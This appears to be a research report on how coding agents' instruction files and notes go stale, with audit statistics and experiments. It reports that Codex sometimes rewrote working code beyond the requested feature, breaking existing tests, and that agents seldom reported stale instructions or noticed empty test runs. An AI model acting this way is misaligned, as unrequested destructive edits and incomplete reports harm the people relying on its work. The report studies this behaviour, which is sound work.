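# Stale documentation, runbooks and technical debt as precedents for keeping an AI agent's knowledge store accurate

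## Why written knowledge goes out of date, and what an agent's knowledge store is

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task step by step, running commands, searching files and reading the results before choosing its next action. Most of the evidence below comes from coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot. They work inside a repository, the collection of files and recorded changes that makes up a software project. Many of them depend on a knowledge store, which is written material that lasts between sessions and that the agent reads and may edit. It includes instruction files, stored procedures, notes and saved lessons.

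An agent needs a knowledge store because the model does not remember earlier sessions. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that each Claude Code session starts with a fresh context window (the text a model can take into account at one time). A correction that a user typed on Monday therefore has no effect on Tuesday unless a person or the agent wrote it down. The written text then goes out of date as the system it describes changes. Software teams have had this trouble with wikis, operating procedures and neglected code for decades. Their experience is an obvious place to look for remedies, though remedies meant for human readers may not suit an agent.

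### What the store contains

An entry is a single statement, rule, command or procedure in the store. The home page of AGENTS.md, an open format for instruction files used by more than 60,000 open-source projects, has sample files with several kinds of entry. Some are facts about where things are (the plan for the automated checks is in a certain folder). Others are style rules (single quotes, no semicolons) or commands (`pnpm test` runs the tests). One is a conditional procedure (after moving files, run the linter). The store also holds lessons from earlier sessions, for example that one group of tests needs a local database running.

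Two surveys of GitHub measured how often agent instruction files include different kinds of content. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, collected 2,303 files and read a sample of 332. They found testing procedures in 75.9% of the sample, details of how to write the code in 70.8% and descriptions of the architecture in 68.1%. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, sorted the sections of 3,387 files into different categories. Averaged over four file formats, 81.2% of files had rules on what the agent should and should not do, 71.0% had build or installation commands and 70.7% described the layout of the repository. The percentages are not directly comparable because the categories differ, but in both surveys much of a typical file consists of commands, paths and structure. These are the entries that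 a change in the code can make false. A test command, for example, stops working when someone moves the tests, though a rule against committing passwords may hold for a decade.

The parts of the store differ in who writes them and when the agent reads them.

| Part | Who writes it | Typical entry | When the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file (AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md) | People, sometimes from an agent's draft | A test command, a naming rule | In full, at the start of every session |
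| Skill | People, and in some systems agents | The steps of a release | Name and description at the start, the rest when a task calls for it |
| Saved notes | The agent | A quirk of the build, a user's preference | An index at the start, details on demand |

A skill is a stored procedure, with or without code. According to the Agent Skills documentation, each skill's name and description take up 50 to 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) at the start of a session, so an agent can have twenty skills available without reading twenty procedures. Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines, or the first 25 kilobytes, of the index to its saved notes at the start of each session. Instruction files have no such limit, but Anthropic advises users to keep them under 200 lines because longer files take up more of the context window and the model follows them less reliably.

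People write most instruction files, usually with one person writing each. Shanto and colleagues found a median of one contributor per file in every format. On average, only 18.8% of files had any information about owners or contacts, so a later reader often has nobody to ask. Agents write the notes, but these can become instructions too. *Inside the Scaffold*, a 2026 comparison of the source code of coding agents, describes a tool in Google's Gemini CLI that appends the agent's notes to GEMINI.md, which later sessions load as instructions. GitHub (2026) has built a memory for Copilot that its coding, reviewing and command-line agents share, so one agent's mistaken note can reach the others. In the experimental system described in *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), the agent may add to its notes but never edits or deletes one. Several sessions can therefore read the file safely at the same time, but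 any errors stay in it.

### How drift starts

Drift is the growing gap between a document and the system it describes. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, attribute it to a difference in how people find errors in code and in documents. Compilers, automated tests and continuous integration (a service that rebuilds and retests a project after each change) constantly check the code, so a mismatch between two pieces of code soon shows. No such tools run on the text of a wiki, which people update by hand, when they think of it, and often only in part.

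*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) describes one such sentence. The AGENTS.md file of pyflow, a framework for analysing programs, listed `pytest tests/ifds` as the command for one group of tests. In July 2026 the developers moved those tests to `tests/analysis/ifds`. A program that imported something from the old folder would have failed at its next run, and somebody would have had to fix it. The outdated line in AGENTS.md made nothing fail, and it was still there after two later edits of the file.

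That line is stale, meaning it was correct when its author wrote it but is now wrong. An entry can also be wrong from the start, because a person misremembered a path or an agent drew a false conclusion from one bad run. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) distinguishes these cases for claims about file paths by replaying a project's history. A claim is valid when written if the path existed at the commit (the recorded change) that added the claim, and never valid if it did not. A claim that was valid when written is stale if the path later disappeared while the claim remained.

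A stale entry can be easier to catch than one that was wrong from the start. A team that reviews its documents whenever the code changes may catch a stale entry, because the change prompts a review. No such change prompts a review of an entry that was always wrong. Automated search can miss it too. Treude and Baltes used a consistency checker, a program that compares statements in a document with the system they describe and flags mismatches. Their checker looks for each name in the code at two points, the document's first commit and the present, and discards names missing at both, since most of these are ordinary words. This also discards any path that never existed. Some entries, such as a team's agreement on how to write comments, contain nothing a checker could compare with the code.

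Frequent editing does not prevent instruction files from going out of date, because people mostly edit them to add something. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that developers had changed between 59% and 67% of these files more than once, depending on the tool. Shanto and colleagues, using records of pull requests (proposed changes to a project), found a roughly consistent result, with a single recorded change for 40.4% of files. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues also read 100 of the later changes closely. Of these, 66 added instructions and 32 reworded existing ones, while deletions appeared only 19 times. Mehtiyev and colleagues studied three stale lines in three projects, which had survived two, four and thirteen later edits to their files.

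Two documents can also become inconsistent with each other. Shanto and colleagues found that when a repository has both an AGENTS.md and a CLAUDE.md, the two files cover nearly the same topics, but fewer than one in three section headings match. A developer who corrects "Running tests" in one file has no matching heading to show that "Test commands" in the other needs the same correction.

Treude and Baltes call the staleness of instruction files "context rot". Other researchers mostly use that phrase for a model's weaker recall when its context window has filled up with text. To avoid confusion, this report uses "stale" and "drift" instead.

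### Documentation, runbooks and debt

The closest precedent for an agent's knowledge store is ordinary software documentation, such as README files (a project's introductory page), wikis, code comments and installation guides. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues, summarizing earlier studies, report that developers maintain these documents far less actively than code. Developers tend to write a README early in a project and afterwards correct its formatting and links. Researchers responded by building consistency checkers for each kind of document, which compare comments with the functions they describe, published descriptions of programming interfaces with the interfaces themselves, and installation guides with the actual build settings. Treude and Baltes argue that these tools are ready to use on agents' instruction files, and they ran one, unmodified, on such files.

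A runbook is a written procedure for operating a system or handling a failure. It might say what to check when a database stops accepting connections, which command restarts it, and whom to call if that fails. Microsoft calls its runbooks troubleshooting guides. Engineers may open a runbook only a few times a year, usually when something has already broken, so a wrong step can go unnoticed for months. Each step also relies on the one before, so one renamed server in step two can make steps three to nine useless, whereas a single wrong fact in a wiki misleads on one point. The counterpart in an agent's store is a skill, which Anthropic recommends creating when part of CLAUDE.md has turned from a fact into a procedure. An agent loads a skill's full text only when a task calls for it, so a skill for a quarterly release can go out of date unnoticed, just like a runbook for a rare failure.

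The third precedent is technical debt, a metaphor from Ward Cunningham's 1992 report on WyCASH+, a program for managing portfolios of short-term securities. His small team had grown the program from a prototype and rewritten its older parts many times. "Shipping first time code is like going into debt," Cunningham wrote in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*. A little debt speeds the work if the team soon repays it with a rewrite. Until then, every minute that programmers spend on code that is not quite right is interest, and enough unpaid debt can bring a whole engineering organization to a halt. Cunningham had no separate word for the sum owed, which is now usually called the principal. Technical debt is a shortcut or neglected repair that makes later work harder. Its principal is the work needed for the repair, and its interest is the extra work that people or agents do until someone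 makes the repair.

Cunningham meant immature code, but later writers broadened the term. *Managing Technical Debt*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes first-time code as only one source of debt. Another is missing, wrong or outdated documentation, called documentation debt. Mehtiyev and colleagues apply the terms principal and interest to the stale line in pyflow. The principal is a one-line edit. To measure the interest, they planted a small bug and had an agent fix it, once with the stale command in the file and once with the right one. The agent needed six tool calls (each a single search, edit or command) with the stale command and four with the right one.

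The debt metaphor fits stale entries only loosely. Interest on a loan builds up over time, but a stale entry causes problems only in sessions that act on it, so the harm depends on how often it is used. Borrowers also choose to take on debt, as Cunningham's team did whenever it shipped early, but whoever moved pyflow's tests may not have known that AGENTS.md mentioned them. In *Technical Debt*, Martin Fowler objects instead that teams taking on debt to go faster find themselves slower within weeks, so they should not plan as if they had a long-term loan.

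### A store of 200 entries

The later calculations all use the same invented repository, which has a store of 200 entries and where agents run 50 sessions a day. The numbers are round and describe a busy project. The median instruction file in the survey by Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues had about 335 to 535 words, depending on the tool, so a store of 200 entries would normally include skills and notes as well as an instruction file.

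If all 200 entries load in each of 50 daily sessions, agents read 10,000 entries a day. They read each entry 50 times a day, or 1,500 times in a 30-day month. Suppose one entry is wrong and one session in ten acts on it. The mistake then does harm five times a day. If the entry is instead in a skill that one session in fifty loads, agents read it once a day, so the mistake does less harm but takes longer to notice.

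These figures show one way an agent differs from the people wikis and runbooks were written for. A developer looks up the test command once or twice and then remembers it, while an agent reads it again in every session. This repetition could multiply the harm of a wrong entry, but it could also expose the error sooner than in a wiki that nobody opens. Finding out which effect is larger requires measurement.

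A developer who discovers that the tests have moved will remember it, and may tell a colleague, even if nobody corrects the page. An agent will not carry the discovery into its next session unless it edits the store. However, Mehtiyev and colleagues point out that a person can work around an outdated reference without leaving a record, while an agent's workaround may show in the log of its tool calls. This raises the questions of whether agents write back what they find out, and whether a team can use the logs when they do not.

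Agents may also treat entries as orders where a person would treat them as advice, possibly outdated. Anthropic describes the contents of CLAUDE.md as context that Claude Code does not enforce, and does not guarantee that the model will comply. But according to the AGENTS.md page, an agent will try to run the test commands listed in the file, and most entries are written in the imperative. When an entry and the code disagree, which does the agent follow, and does it report the disagreement?

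## Measuring how much of a store is wrong

To know how far it can trust a knowledge store, a team has to audit it by checking entries against the system they describe. Researchers have done this in public repositories for file paths and for rules about which parts of a program may use which other parts. Both times, a program listed apparent errors, and a person who reviewed a sample or all of them rejected more than a third, so an audit that relies only on the program's list will overstate the problem.

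### How to audit a store

An audit starts by splitting the text into statements that can be checked separately. For example, the line "Run `pnpm test` in `packages/api` before every commit" contains a path, a command and a rule about when to run it. Anyone can check whether the folder exists and try the command, but only the team can say whether it still wants the tests run that often.

A team can check every entry in a store of 200, but a store of several thousand needs a random sample, and small samples give imprecise estimates. If a team draws 50 entries and finds three wrong, its best estimate of the error rate is 6%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 16%.

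The auditor compares each sampled entry with the current system. If they disagree, the auditor checks the project's history to see whether the entry was ever correct. In the version-control program Git, `git log -S` followed by a phrase lists the commits that added or removed that phrase, so the auditor can look at the project as it stood when the entry was written. Whether an entry is stale or was wrong from the start affects the remedy, because checking entries as they are written would catch a path that never existed but not one that a later change removes.

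Large audits need a program to make the comparisons, and such programs flag some correct entries and pass some wrong ones. The auditor therefore has to read some of the flagged entries and some of the passed ones.

### How many paths are wrong

Bachan Ghimire and Daniela Damian of the University of Victoria followed this procedure in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*. They started from a public dataset of 36,710 projects that its compilers had classified as real software rather than tutorials or homework, and kept the 3,346 whose instruction files named at least one path. Their program collected anything written as code that looked like a path and contained a slash, and also read folder diagrams. It discarded web addresses, placeholders and folders that the project tells Git to ignore. In early 2026 the instruction files contained 41,090 path claims across 3,227 of the projects,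 with a median of nine per project. Only 521 of the same projects had a README with any path claims, and those READMEs contained 1,857 in total.

The program could not find 2,182 (5.3%) of the paths in the instruction files. Ghimire and Damian read a random sample of 180 of the missing paths and found that 76 (42%) were real errors. Another 53 were not repository paths, 20 were placeholders or examples, 18 were text that the program had misread, and 13 were files that a build creates or Git ignores. Multiplying 5.3% by 0.42 gives an estimated error rate of 2.2%, with a 95% interval from 1.9% to 2.6%. They also read 100 of the paths that the program had found and judged 99 correct, so few of those were errors. Two sessions of Claude Opus 5.5 proposed the label for each path, and Ghimire checked the evidence and chose the final label. No second person reviewed the path labels, and a reviewer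 who sees a suggested answer first may lean towards it.

For READMEs the raw figure was 12.2%, more than twice that for instruction files, but only 29% of the sampled cases were real errors. READMEs often show paths in the user's own project, which are not meant to exist in the repository. The corrected rate was 3.5% (2.7% to 4.6%). In the 453 projects where both documents named paths, the corrected rates were about 2.1% for instruction files and 3.3% for READMEs. Ghimire and Damian regard the two as similar, but over the full sample the interval for READMEs lies just above that for instruction files, which suggests that READMEs have a somewhat higher error rate.

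They also compared instruction files by whether the first commit had a visible sign of a coding agent, such as a line naming Claude as co-author. About a quarter did. In those files 4.9% of the paths were missing, against 5.5% in the others, but nobody checked by hand how many of the missing paths in each group were errors. The second group also includes files begun by agents that left no sign, and a file that an agent began may have had many human editors since. The comparison gives no reason to think that agents write worse paths than people, but it could not detect a small difference.

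Ghimire and Damian estimate that 56% of the real errors were wrong from the start and 44% had gone stale. Of the 2,182 missing paths, 1,737 had never existed while the claim was in the file. In the sample, 31% of these were real errors, compared with 30 of the 32 paths that had once existed. The estimate applies these rates to all the missing paths. The errors that were wrong from the start included a file called `SKILL.md` that the instructions spelled `skill.md`, folders from a planned layout that nobody built, and some files that seem to have been invented.

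### Why a second count came out higher

Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, got much larger numbers from 452 GitHub repositories measured on 18 October 2026, all with more than 50,000 stars, a measure of popularity. Of these, 220 (48.67%) had an instruction file in the main folder or in `.github`, and together they had 367 such files. The median file had gone 48 days without an edit, and its repository had received 229 commits in that time. Gholinejad also measured the share of paths in each file that did not match anything in the repository, which depended heavily on what counted as a path.

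| What counts as a path | Median share unmatched per file | Share unmatched, all files together | Files with at least one unmatched path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any path-like text, as defined before the data collection | 22% | 32% | 71% |
| The same, without bare file extensions and build folders | 18% | 30% | 68% |
| The same again, and only text with a slash | 9.5% | 19% | 61% |

Most of the excess comes from differences in how the studies matched paths. Gholinejad's program looked for a file name without a slash only in the main folder and next to the instruction file, so it counted `config.ts` as unmatched if the file was three folders down. Ghimire and Damian did not collect names without a slash, and they accepted a path that matched the end of a longer one, which helps when an instruction file describes one package in a large repository. Even in Gholinejad's narrowest version, 19% of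 paths had no match, over three times the raw 5.3%. He did not establish how many of those were errors, and he notes that some, such as the Git branch name `origin/main`, are not paths. The 2.2% figure is therefore the better estimate of how many paths are wrong, although it comes from a broader and less famous set of projects.

The measured error rate also depends on whether one counts projects or individual paths. In Ghimire and Damian's audit, about 95% of paths were fine, but 28% of projects had at least one apparent error (a missing path). Treude and Baltes's consistency checker flagged a similar share of repositories, 23.0%.

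In the snapshot, files that had gone through more commits without an edit did not have a larger share of unmatched paths. The rank correlation was −0.15, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no association, though the measure is noisy. A team planning an audit therefore cannot find the bad files by looking for those that have gone longest without an edit. Gholinejad has a reason to expect drift, since the same paper presents his own tool against stale knowledge, but he reported that this result did not support the idea that errors accumulate as the code changes.

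### How soon paths go stale

A snapshot shows how many entries are wrong on one day. To see how they became wrong, Ghimire and Damian replayed the history of each file and followed 44,732 path claims that had been correct when written. Of these, 1,151 (2.6%) went stale during the observed period. Because some claims could be followed for much longer than others, they calculated a rate of 0.99 stale claims per 100 claim-months, where a claim-month is one claim followed for one month. READMEs had a higher overall rate of 1.74, but in the 441 projects where both kinds of document named paths, the rates were almost equal, at 1.86 for instruction files and 1.83 for READMEs.

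Claims that went stale mostly did so early. The median time from writing the claim to removing the path was 20 days, and 59% went stale within a month. Ghimire and Damian suggest that teams may still be reorganizing their code when they write the file. Part of the pattern must also come from the short observation period. The median file had only 67 days of history, so for about half the files the study could not observe claims going stale later than that.

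By the end of the period, developers or their agents had removed or corrected 706 of the 1,151 stale claims, or 61%. About 430 of those corrections (also 61%) came in the same commit that moved the code, so no later session could have read the wrong version. Developers or their agents corrected about 275 of the remaining 720 or so later, and 445 were still wrong at the end, a median of 59 days after the path had vanished. A stale path that survived the commit that broke it therefore had less than a 40% chance of being corrected during the study.

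The rates varied with the type of file and the path's position in it. The last column below is the rate at which claims went stale multiplied by the share of stale claims that nobody fixed.

| Where the path stands | Stale per 100 claim-months | Share of stale claims fixed | Stale and left unfixed, per 100 claim-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | 1.20 | 73% | 0.32 |
| CLAUDE.md | 0.95 | 59% | 0.39 |
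| Copilot's instruction file | 0.77 | 43% | 0.44 |
| Sections on structure or architecture | 0.72 | 59% | 0.30 |
| Other sections | 1.53 | 64% | 0.55 |

Paths in Copilot's files went stale least often, yet these files accumulated the most uncorrected errors because people seldom repaired them. A team that measured only how often entries go stale would misjudge which file needs attention. Paths outside the structure sections did worse on staleness and repair taken together, perhaps because a developer who moves a folder remembers to update the folder list but not the sentence about tests further down.

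### Rules that the code already breaks

Dependency rules, such as "the GUI must not import cmk/base", forbid one part of a program from importing (using code from) another. They are harder to audit than paths, which either exist or don't. Ghimire and Damian used a keyword filter to find 1,645 candidate sentences, and Claude Opus 5.5 picked out the 357 that were dependency rules. About half of these named parts that nobody could map to folders or were uncheckable for other reasons. The rest yielded 184 checkable rules from 115 projects, after Ghimire compared the model's structured version of each with the original sentence. An ordinary program then read the import statements in the code, both at the commit that added the rule and at the end of the period.

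The program reported that the code already broke 51 of the rules on the day they were written. Ghimire read all 51 and confirmed 33, which is 18% of the 184. In most of the other cases, the program had applied the rule too literally, for instance by missing an exception the team had recorded elsewhere. A second reviewer agreed with 49 of the 51 labels. The true share is probably higher, because the program had missed violations of five rules in a sample of 40 it had passed.

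Most of these rules were broken from the start rather than through later drift. In 26 of the 33 cases, every offending import was older than the project's first instruction file. The program found only four rules that held at first and failed later, and 50 of the 51 it flagged at the start still failed at the end. New violations were rare. Of the 7,480 later commits that could have broken a rule, 14 did. The rate was 0.29% for commits with signs of an agent and 0.16% for the others, but 14 cases are too few to establish a difference.

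Whether such a rule is wrong depends on what its author meant by it. One project's file forbids importing MUI, a library of interface components, and adds that the team is removing it. The code contained 132 such imports when the team wrote this and 74 at the end of the period. The rule was false as a description of the existing code, but it was a sound instruction for new code, and the team was acting on it. Another project forbids a standard Go package in its business code, which imported it 107 times at both the start and the end of the period. The team may not have started on that goal yet, or may have quietly dropped it.

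An auditor who marks every violated rule as an error would tell the first team to delete a rule it needs. The audit should therefore record whether each entry states a fact or a goal, and compare only the facts with the code. For goals, it should check whether the text says that the code does not comply yet. Ghimire and Damian recommend writing down the target, the current exceptions and the direction of change. Most of the files they read don't include this information, so an agent that reads the Go rule also finds 107 examples that break it, with no explanation.

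### How people maintain documents for other people

Of the documents people write for each other, code comments are the closest to an instruction file, because they sit in the same repository as the code they describe. Wen, Nagy and colleagues analysed 3.3 million commits from 1,500 Java projects in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Code-Comment Inconsistencies*. *CCISolver* (2025), a paper about a tool that detects and repairs outdated comments, still calls this the most extensive study of how code and comments change together. Wen and colleagues found that 7% of code changes came with a change to the comments on the same method, and 13% with a change to the class comment. The two groups may overlap, so between 13% and 20% of code changes came with a comment change of either kind.

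The other 80% did not necessarily make a comment stale, since a programmer can speed up a method without affecting what its comment says. The figure shows how often a comment could have become stale. Renaming, which also breaks paths, was among the changes least likely to prompt an update. In the Alluxio project, a developer renamed a variable that one comment mentioned, and the comment kept the old name for 20 days. When people do update comments, they usually do it at once. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work by Fluri and colleagues on three open-source projects, where 97% of the comment changes caused by a code change came in the same revision. Paths in instruction files are also usually corrected at once, but less consistently, with 61% of corrections made in the commit that moved the code.

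Documents kept far from the code fare worse. *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) examined 52,177 answers on a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Each answer had a comment containing a word such as "outdated" or "deprecated". For 58.4% of them, the comment came within a day of posting, so the answer was probably obsolete when it was written. In a sample of 669 that the researchers had verified by hand, authors or other users had updated only 20.5%, after 119 days on average. Only 24.3% of the warnings came from the answer's own author.

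These numbers cover only answers that somebody flagged, so they don't give a rate of decay for the whole site. New answers also get the most readers, which makes early errors more visible than late ones. Two other counts by Zhang and colleagues don't depend on reader complaints. They tested all 5.5 million links in Stack Overflow answers and found 11.9% dead. They also compared answers with the official list of RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet protocols. Of the 10,793 answers that mentioned an RFC since replaced by a newer one, only 611 (5.7%) had been updated. Some of the others may still be right, since a replaced RFC can remain accurate on the point an answer cites it for. Still, 5.7% is far below the 61% of stale paths that people fixed in instruction files. One likely reason is that whoever moves a folder can edit the instruction file in the same commit, while the engineers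 who replace an RFC have no connection to the answers that cite it.

An audit of existing entries also misses whatever the store leaves out. In *Software Documentation Issues Unveiled*, Aghajani, Nagy and colleagues classified 878 emails, forum threads, bug reports and proposed changes about documentation. Of the 485 that concerned its content, over half (268) were about missing information, 190 were about outdated information and 72 were about incorrect information. Outdated documentation outnumbered incorrect documentation by more than two to one, while Ghimire and Damian found slightly more paths that were wrong from the start than had gone stale. The two studies count different things, because Aghajani and colleagues counted what people discussed. They also define outdated much as this report defines stale, but include manuals that don't mention a new feature.

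Organizations lose unwritten know-how in a different way, when experienced people leave and those who stay forget procedures they no longer use. The text of an entry in a store stays the same however long it goes unused, and it becomes wrong only when the system it describes changes. Regular practice maintains a person's skill, but regular use of an entry keeps it accurate only if somebody corrects the text when it fails. Staff turnover still matters indirectly, because the person who knew whether a rule was a fact or a goal may have left.

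### Two hundred paths after a year

Suppose that all 200 entries in the invented store are paths, all correct when the team wrote them. At 0.99 stale claims per 100 claim-months, the expected number that go stale within a year is 200 × (1 − e^(−0.0099 × 12)), or about 22, given that each entry can go stale only once. If people fix stale entries as often as in Ghimire and Damian's sample, they correct about eight in the commit that breaks them and five later, and about nine stay wrong. With 50 sessions a day that load the whole store, agents would then read a stale path about 450 times a day.

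This calculation is weakest where it extends weeks of data to a year. Ghimire and Damian followed the median claim for 1.7 months, so the estimate assumes that the rate stays constant for seven times that long. If most reorganization happens soon after a team writes its instruction file and the rate halves after the second month, the year's total falls from 22 to about 13. If the rate doubles because a project that has grown needs a larger restructuring, the total rises to about 39. The rate varies about this much within their own data. In the 441 projects whose READMEs also named paths, it was 1.86, which implies about 40 stale entries in a year.

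However, for every path that went stale, people also deleted about four that were still correct. If the team deletes entries at that rate and writes no replacements, fewer will remain to go stale, and the year's total will drop to about 18.

Stale entries also arrive unevenly, which an average doesn't show. In 88% of the projects, no path in an instruction file went stale during the study. A single commit that renames `src/server` can invalidate every entry that mentions it, so a real store might go eight months without an error and then acquire fifteen in an afternoon. The invented repository is also busier than most. The median project in the sample had 1,843 commits in its entire history, and 50 sessions a day, each making one commit, would pass that total in 37 days. A faster-changing repository probably breaks paths faster, but Gholinejad's weak correlation is a reason not to assume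 that errors rise in proportion to commits.

All these rates come from instruction files in public code repositories. People wrote many of those files, and others could see and correct them. The rates do not describe a store that only an agent maintains, whose notes may include conclusions about how a system behaves as well as folder names. The share that gets fixed is especially hard to apply to such a store. In a system like MUSE-Autoskill, the agent can add notes but never edit or delete them, so all 22 entries would still be wrong at the end of the year.

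## What a stale entry costs, and whether the agent should follow it

The harm from a stale entry depends on whether something stops the agent that acts on it. A test command that points to a missing folder fails as soon as the agent runs it. An outdated style rule causes no error, because an agent can write code in the old style as easily as in the new one. Three research groups tested these situations in the second half of 2026. Agents given an outdated path lost some time and then found the right place, but agents given an outdated convention nearly always followed it. This raises the question of whether they should have followed the existing code instead.

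### Three stale lines in real projects

Mehtiyev and colleagues had agents fix bugs in three active open-source projects, each with a stale line in its instruction files. They prepared three versions of each project's files, with the line left stale, corrected or removed, and kept everything else the same. The line in pyflow is an outdated test command. The line in cog, a tool for packaging machine-learning models, gives the old location of a file that the developers have moved. The line in aghub, a Rust project, is part of a procedure and puts new code in a folder whose contents are now in a separate package.

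The researchers planted 22 small bugs, each of which made some of the project's own tests fail. They ran Claude Code with Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and repeated each combination of bug, version and model five to seven times, for 732 runs in total. The prompt was only a bug report, and Claude Code loaded the instruction file as it would in any session.

| Stale line | Runs that used the old path when the line was stale | When it was corrected | When it was removed |
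|---|---|---|---|
| pyflow, test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| aghub, procedure | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| cog, file location | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The study's primary measure was whether agents used the old path, and for both models the difference between the stale and corrected versions was far too large to be chance. The projects differed in whether the task led the agent to the stale line. Every pyflow fix ended with running the tests, so agents ran the command in the file. In aghub it depended on the bug report. When the report gave only the general area of the problem, 39 of 40 runs went to the old folder. When it named the faulty function, Haiku mostly searched for that name and used the old folder in 4 of 20 runs. Sonnet used it in 12 of 20, even though the report also gave the function's current location.

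The cog bugs were close to the file named in the stale line, but no agent needed that file to fix them, and none went to the old path. This shows that a stale line can be harmless when an agent's task doesn't involve the file it names. It doesn't show that agents distrust outdated locations, since they might have gone to the old path if a bug had required the file.

Removing the stale line helped less than correcting it. In aghub, agents in 20 runs without the line still went to the old folder, because they guessed its location from the layout of the surrounding code.

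The agents' logs would not have helped a maintainer find the cause, because they show an agent searching a missing folder but not where it got the path. Agents used an old path in 133 runs, and they had mentioned the instruction file beforehand in only two of them.

### A test run that tested nothing

When the pyflow command failed, it looked as if it had succeeded. Pytest, the program that runs the tests, exits with an error when it finds no tests. But the agents piped its output through `tail` or `head` to shorten it, and a shell normally reports only whether the last command in a pipeline worked. In 64 of the 80 runs with the stale command, at least one call ran no tests, and Claude Code marked none of those calls as an error. Haiku also discarded the error message in 16 of its 38 runs on the old path.

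As a result, in 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale command, its first check of the fix ran no tests. This happened in none of its 40 runs with the corrected command.

In 130 of the 133 runs that used an old path, the agents later reached the right place, usually within a few calls and mostly by searching the repository. Counting all three projects, they fixed the bug in 242 of 244 runs with the stale line, 240 with the corrected line and 242 with no line. In four of the pyflow tasks, all 15 of Sonnet's runs produced the same change to the code, byte for byte. A benchmark that counts only fixed bugs would have shown no problem with any version of the file.

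None of the 732 runs edited an instruction file, and no final reply proposed correcting the stale line. Only 21 of the 133 final replies mentioned the mismatch. Whether Sonnet mentioned it seems to have depended on when it ran into the stale command. When the bug report named the function, Sonnet usually ran into the command while checking its fix, and it reported the missing test folder in 17 of 20 runs. With vaguer reports, it ran into the command earlier, while reproducing the bug, and never reported the missing folder. In 22 of 120 aghub runs, Haiku pointed out other outdated parts of CLAUDE.md and often added that it had left them alone because they were not part of the bug.

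Mehtiyev and colleagues asked the agents only to fix a bug, so these figures describe what agents do by default. An agent told to maintain the file might behave quite differently. A team that relies on the default can expect the next session to encounter the same stale line.

### The interest on one line

The extra work was small and hard to measure. On pyflow, Sonnet averaged 7.8 tool calls per run with the stale command and 5.8 with the corrected one, and it made more calls with the stale command in seven of the eight tasks. Mehtiyev and colleagues call this result exploratory. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero on its own, but not after a correction for the number of comparisons they made. Sonnet also read and wrote more tokens with the stale command (195,000 against 152,000), but that difference could be chance.

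Haiku showed the opposite pattern, with 16.0 calls for the stale command and 18.2 for the corrected one. Its runs varied so much that the true effect could be anywhere from 18 fewer calls to 9 more. In aghub, the stale procedure added about two calls for both models when the bug report was vague and almost none when the report named the function. These estimates are exploratory too.

Suppose that every session in the invented repository, which has 50 sessions a day, runs the stale test command and loses two calls. That wastes 100 calls a day, or 3,000 in a 30-day month, when a one-line edit would fix the problem. Even if finding the new folder and correcting the line took 20 calls, the fix would save that many within ten sessions, or a fifth of a day. If the line stayed wrong for 13 days, as an outdated line in a skill file of the database company Supabase did, the sessions would waste 1,300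 calls.

The estimate assumes a model that behaves like Sonnet and a command that every session needs, but Pyflow's command covers only one group of tests. If one session in five works on that part of the code, the waste falls to 600 calls a month and the repair takes a full day to make up for the work it took. Mehtiyev and colleagues measured how much work an agent wastes when it meets a stale line, but nobody has yet measured how often agents meet one in ordinary work. A line like the one in cog wastes nothing, however many sessions load it. A team with limited time should therefore first check the commands that most sessions run.

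Deleting the stale pyflow command did not reduce the number of calls Sonnet made. It used 7.8 calls either way, because without the line it had to work out for itself how to run the tests. In technical debt terms, the interest on this line is therefore the lost benefit of a correct command.

Wasted calls may also be the smaller part of the harm. At Sonnet's rate, the agent in about 24 of the 50 daily sessions would first check its work with a command that runs no tests. The agents in the experiment were fixing small bugs, and all but two Haiku runs went on to run real tests. In longer work, an agent that takes an empty test run as proof could deliver a faulty change, which could easily do more harm than a month of extra searches. A shell setting called `pipefail`, which makes a pipeline fail when any command in it fails, would expose most of these empty runs, but not those where the agent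 discards the error message.

### When nothing stops the agent

An agent can keep following an outdated convention indefinitely, unlike an instruction that refers to a missing folder. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects to see what agents do when their instructions contain such a convention. In one project, the instruction file contained a rule to report progress with `print`, while every existing module used `logging`, Python's standard tool for recording messages. Each project came with a request for a new feature. Building it required four or five choices between two conventions, and the request mentioned none of these choices.

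There were 16 kinds of choice, such as how to store money or signal an error. Each kind appeared in both directions, so some files had a rule to use `print` where the code used `logging`, and others had the reverse. This kept a model's preference for one form from producing a general tendency to follow the file. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol built every feature twice under each of two conditions, for 320 runs.

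In the ordinary condition, 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) matched the stale file, 4.2% matched the existing code, and the rest matched neither. Claude Code followed the file in 86.4% of its choices and Codex in 93.9%. The only exceptions were money and configuration, where Claude Code followed the file less than half the time.

Claude Code pointed out the conflict in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, but only after writing the code in the outdated form. In one reply it said the existing modules went "against CLAUDE.md". Codex mentioned the conflict in 2 of 80 runs. In 20 of the 80 it rewrote working code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines from nine existing files. When Xu and Wu restored the projects' original tests, the tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs. In one project Codex had replaced a set of named constants with plain strings, so the tests could no longer import the constants.

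Claude Code reported conflicts far more often here than in the study of stale paths, although both used Sonnet 5.5. One possible reason is that a new module written with `print` leaves a visible inconsistency in the finished work, whereas a detour around a missing folder doesn't.

The 90.1% figure describes what an agent does once it meets a stale convention. It doesn't measure how often that happens, because the researchers made the file wrong on every choice the agent faced, which is much worse than a typical instruction file.

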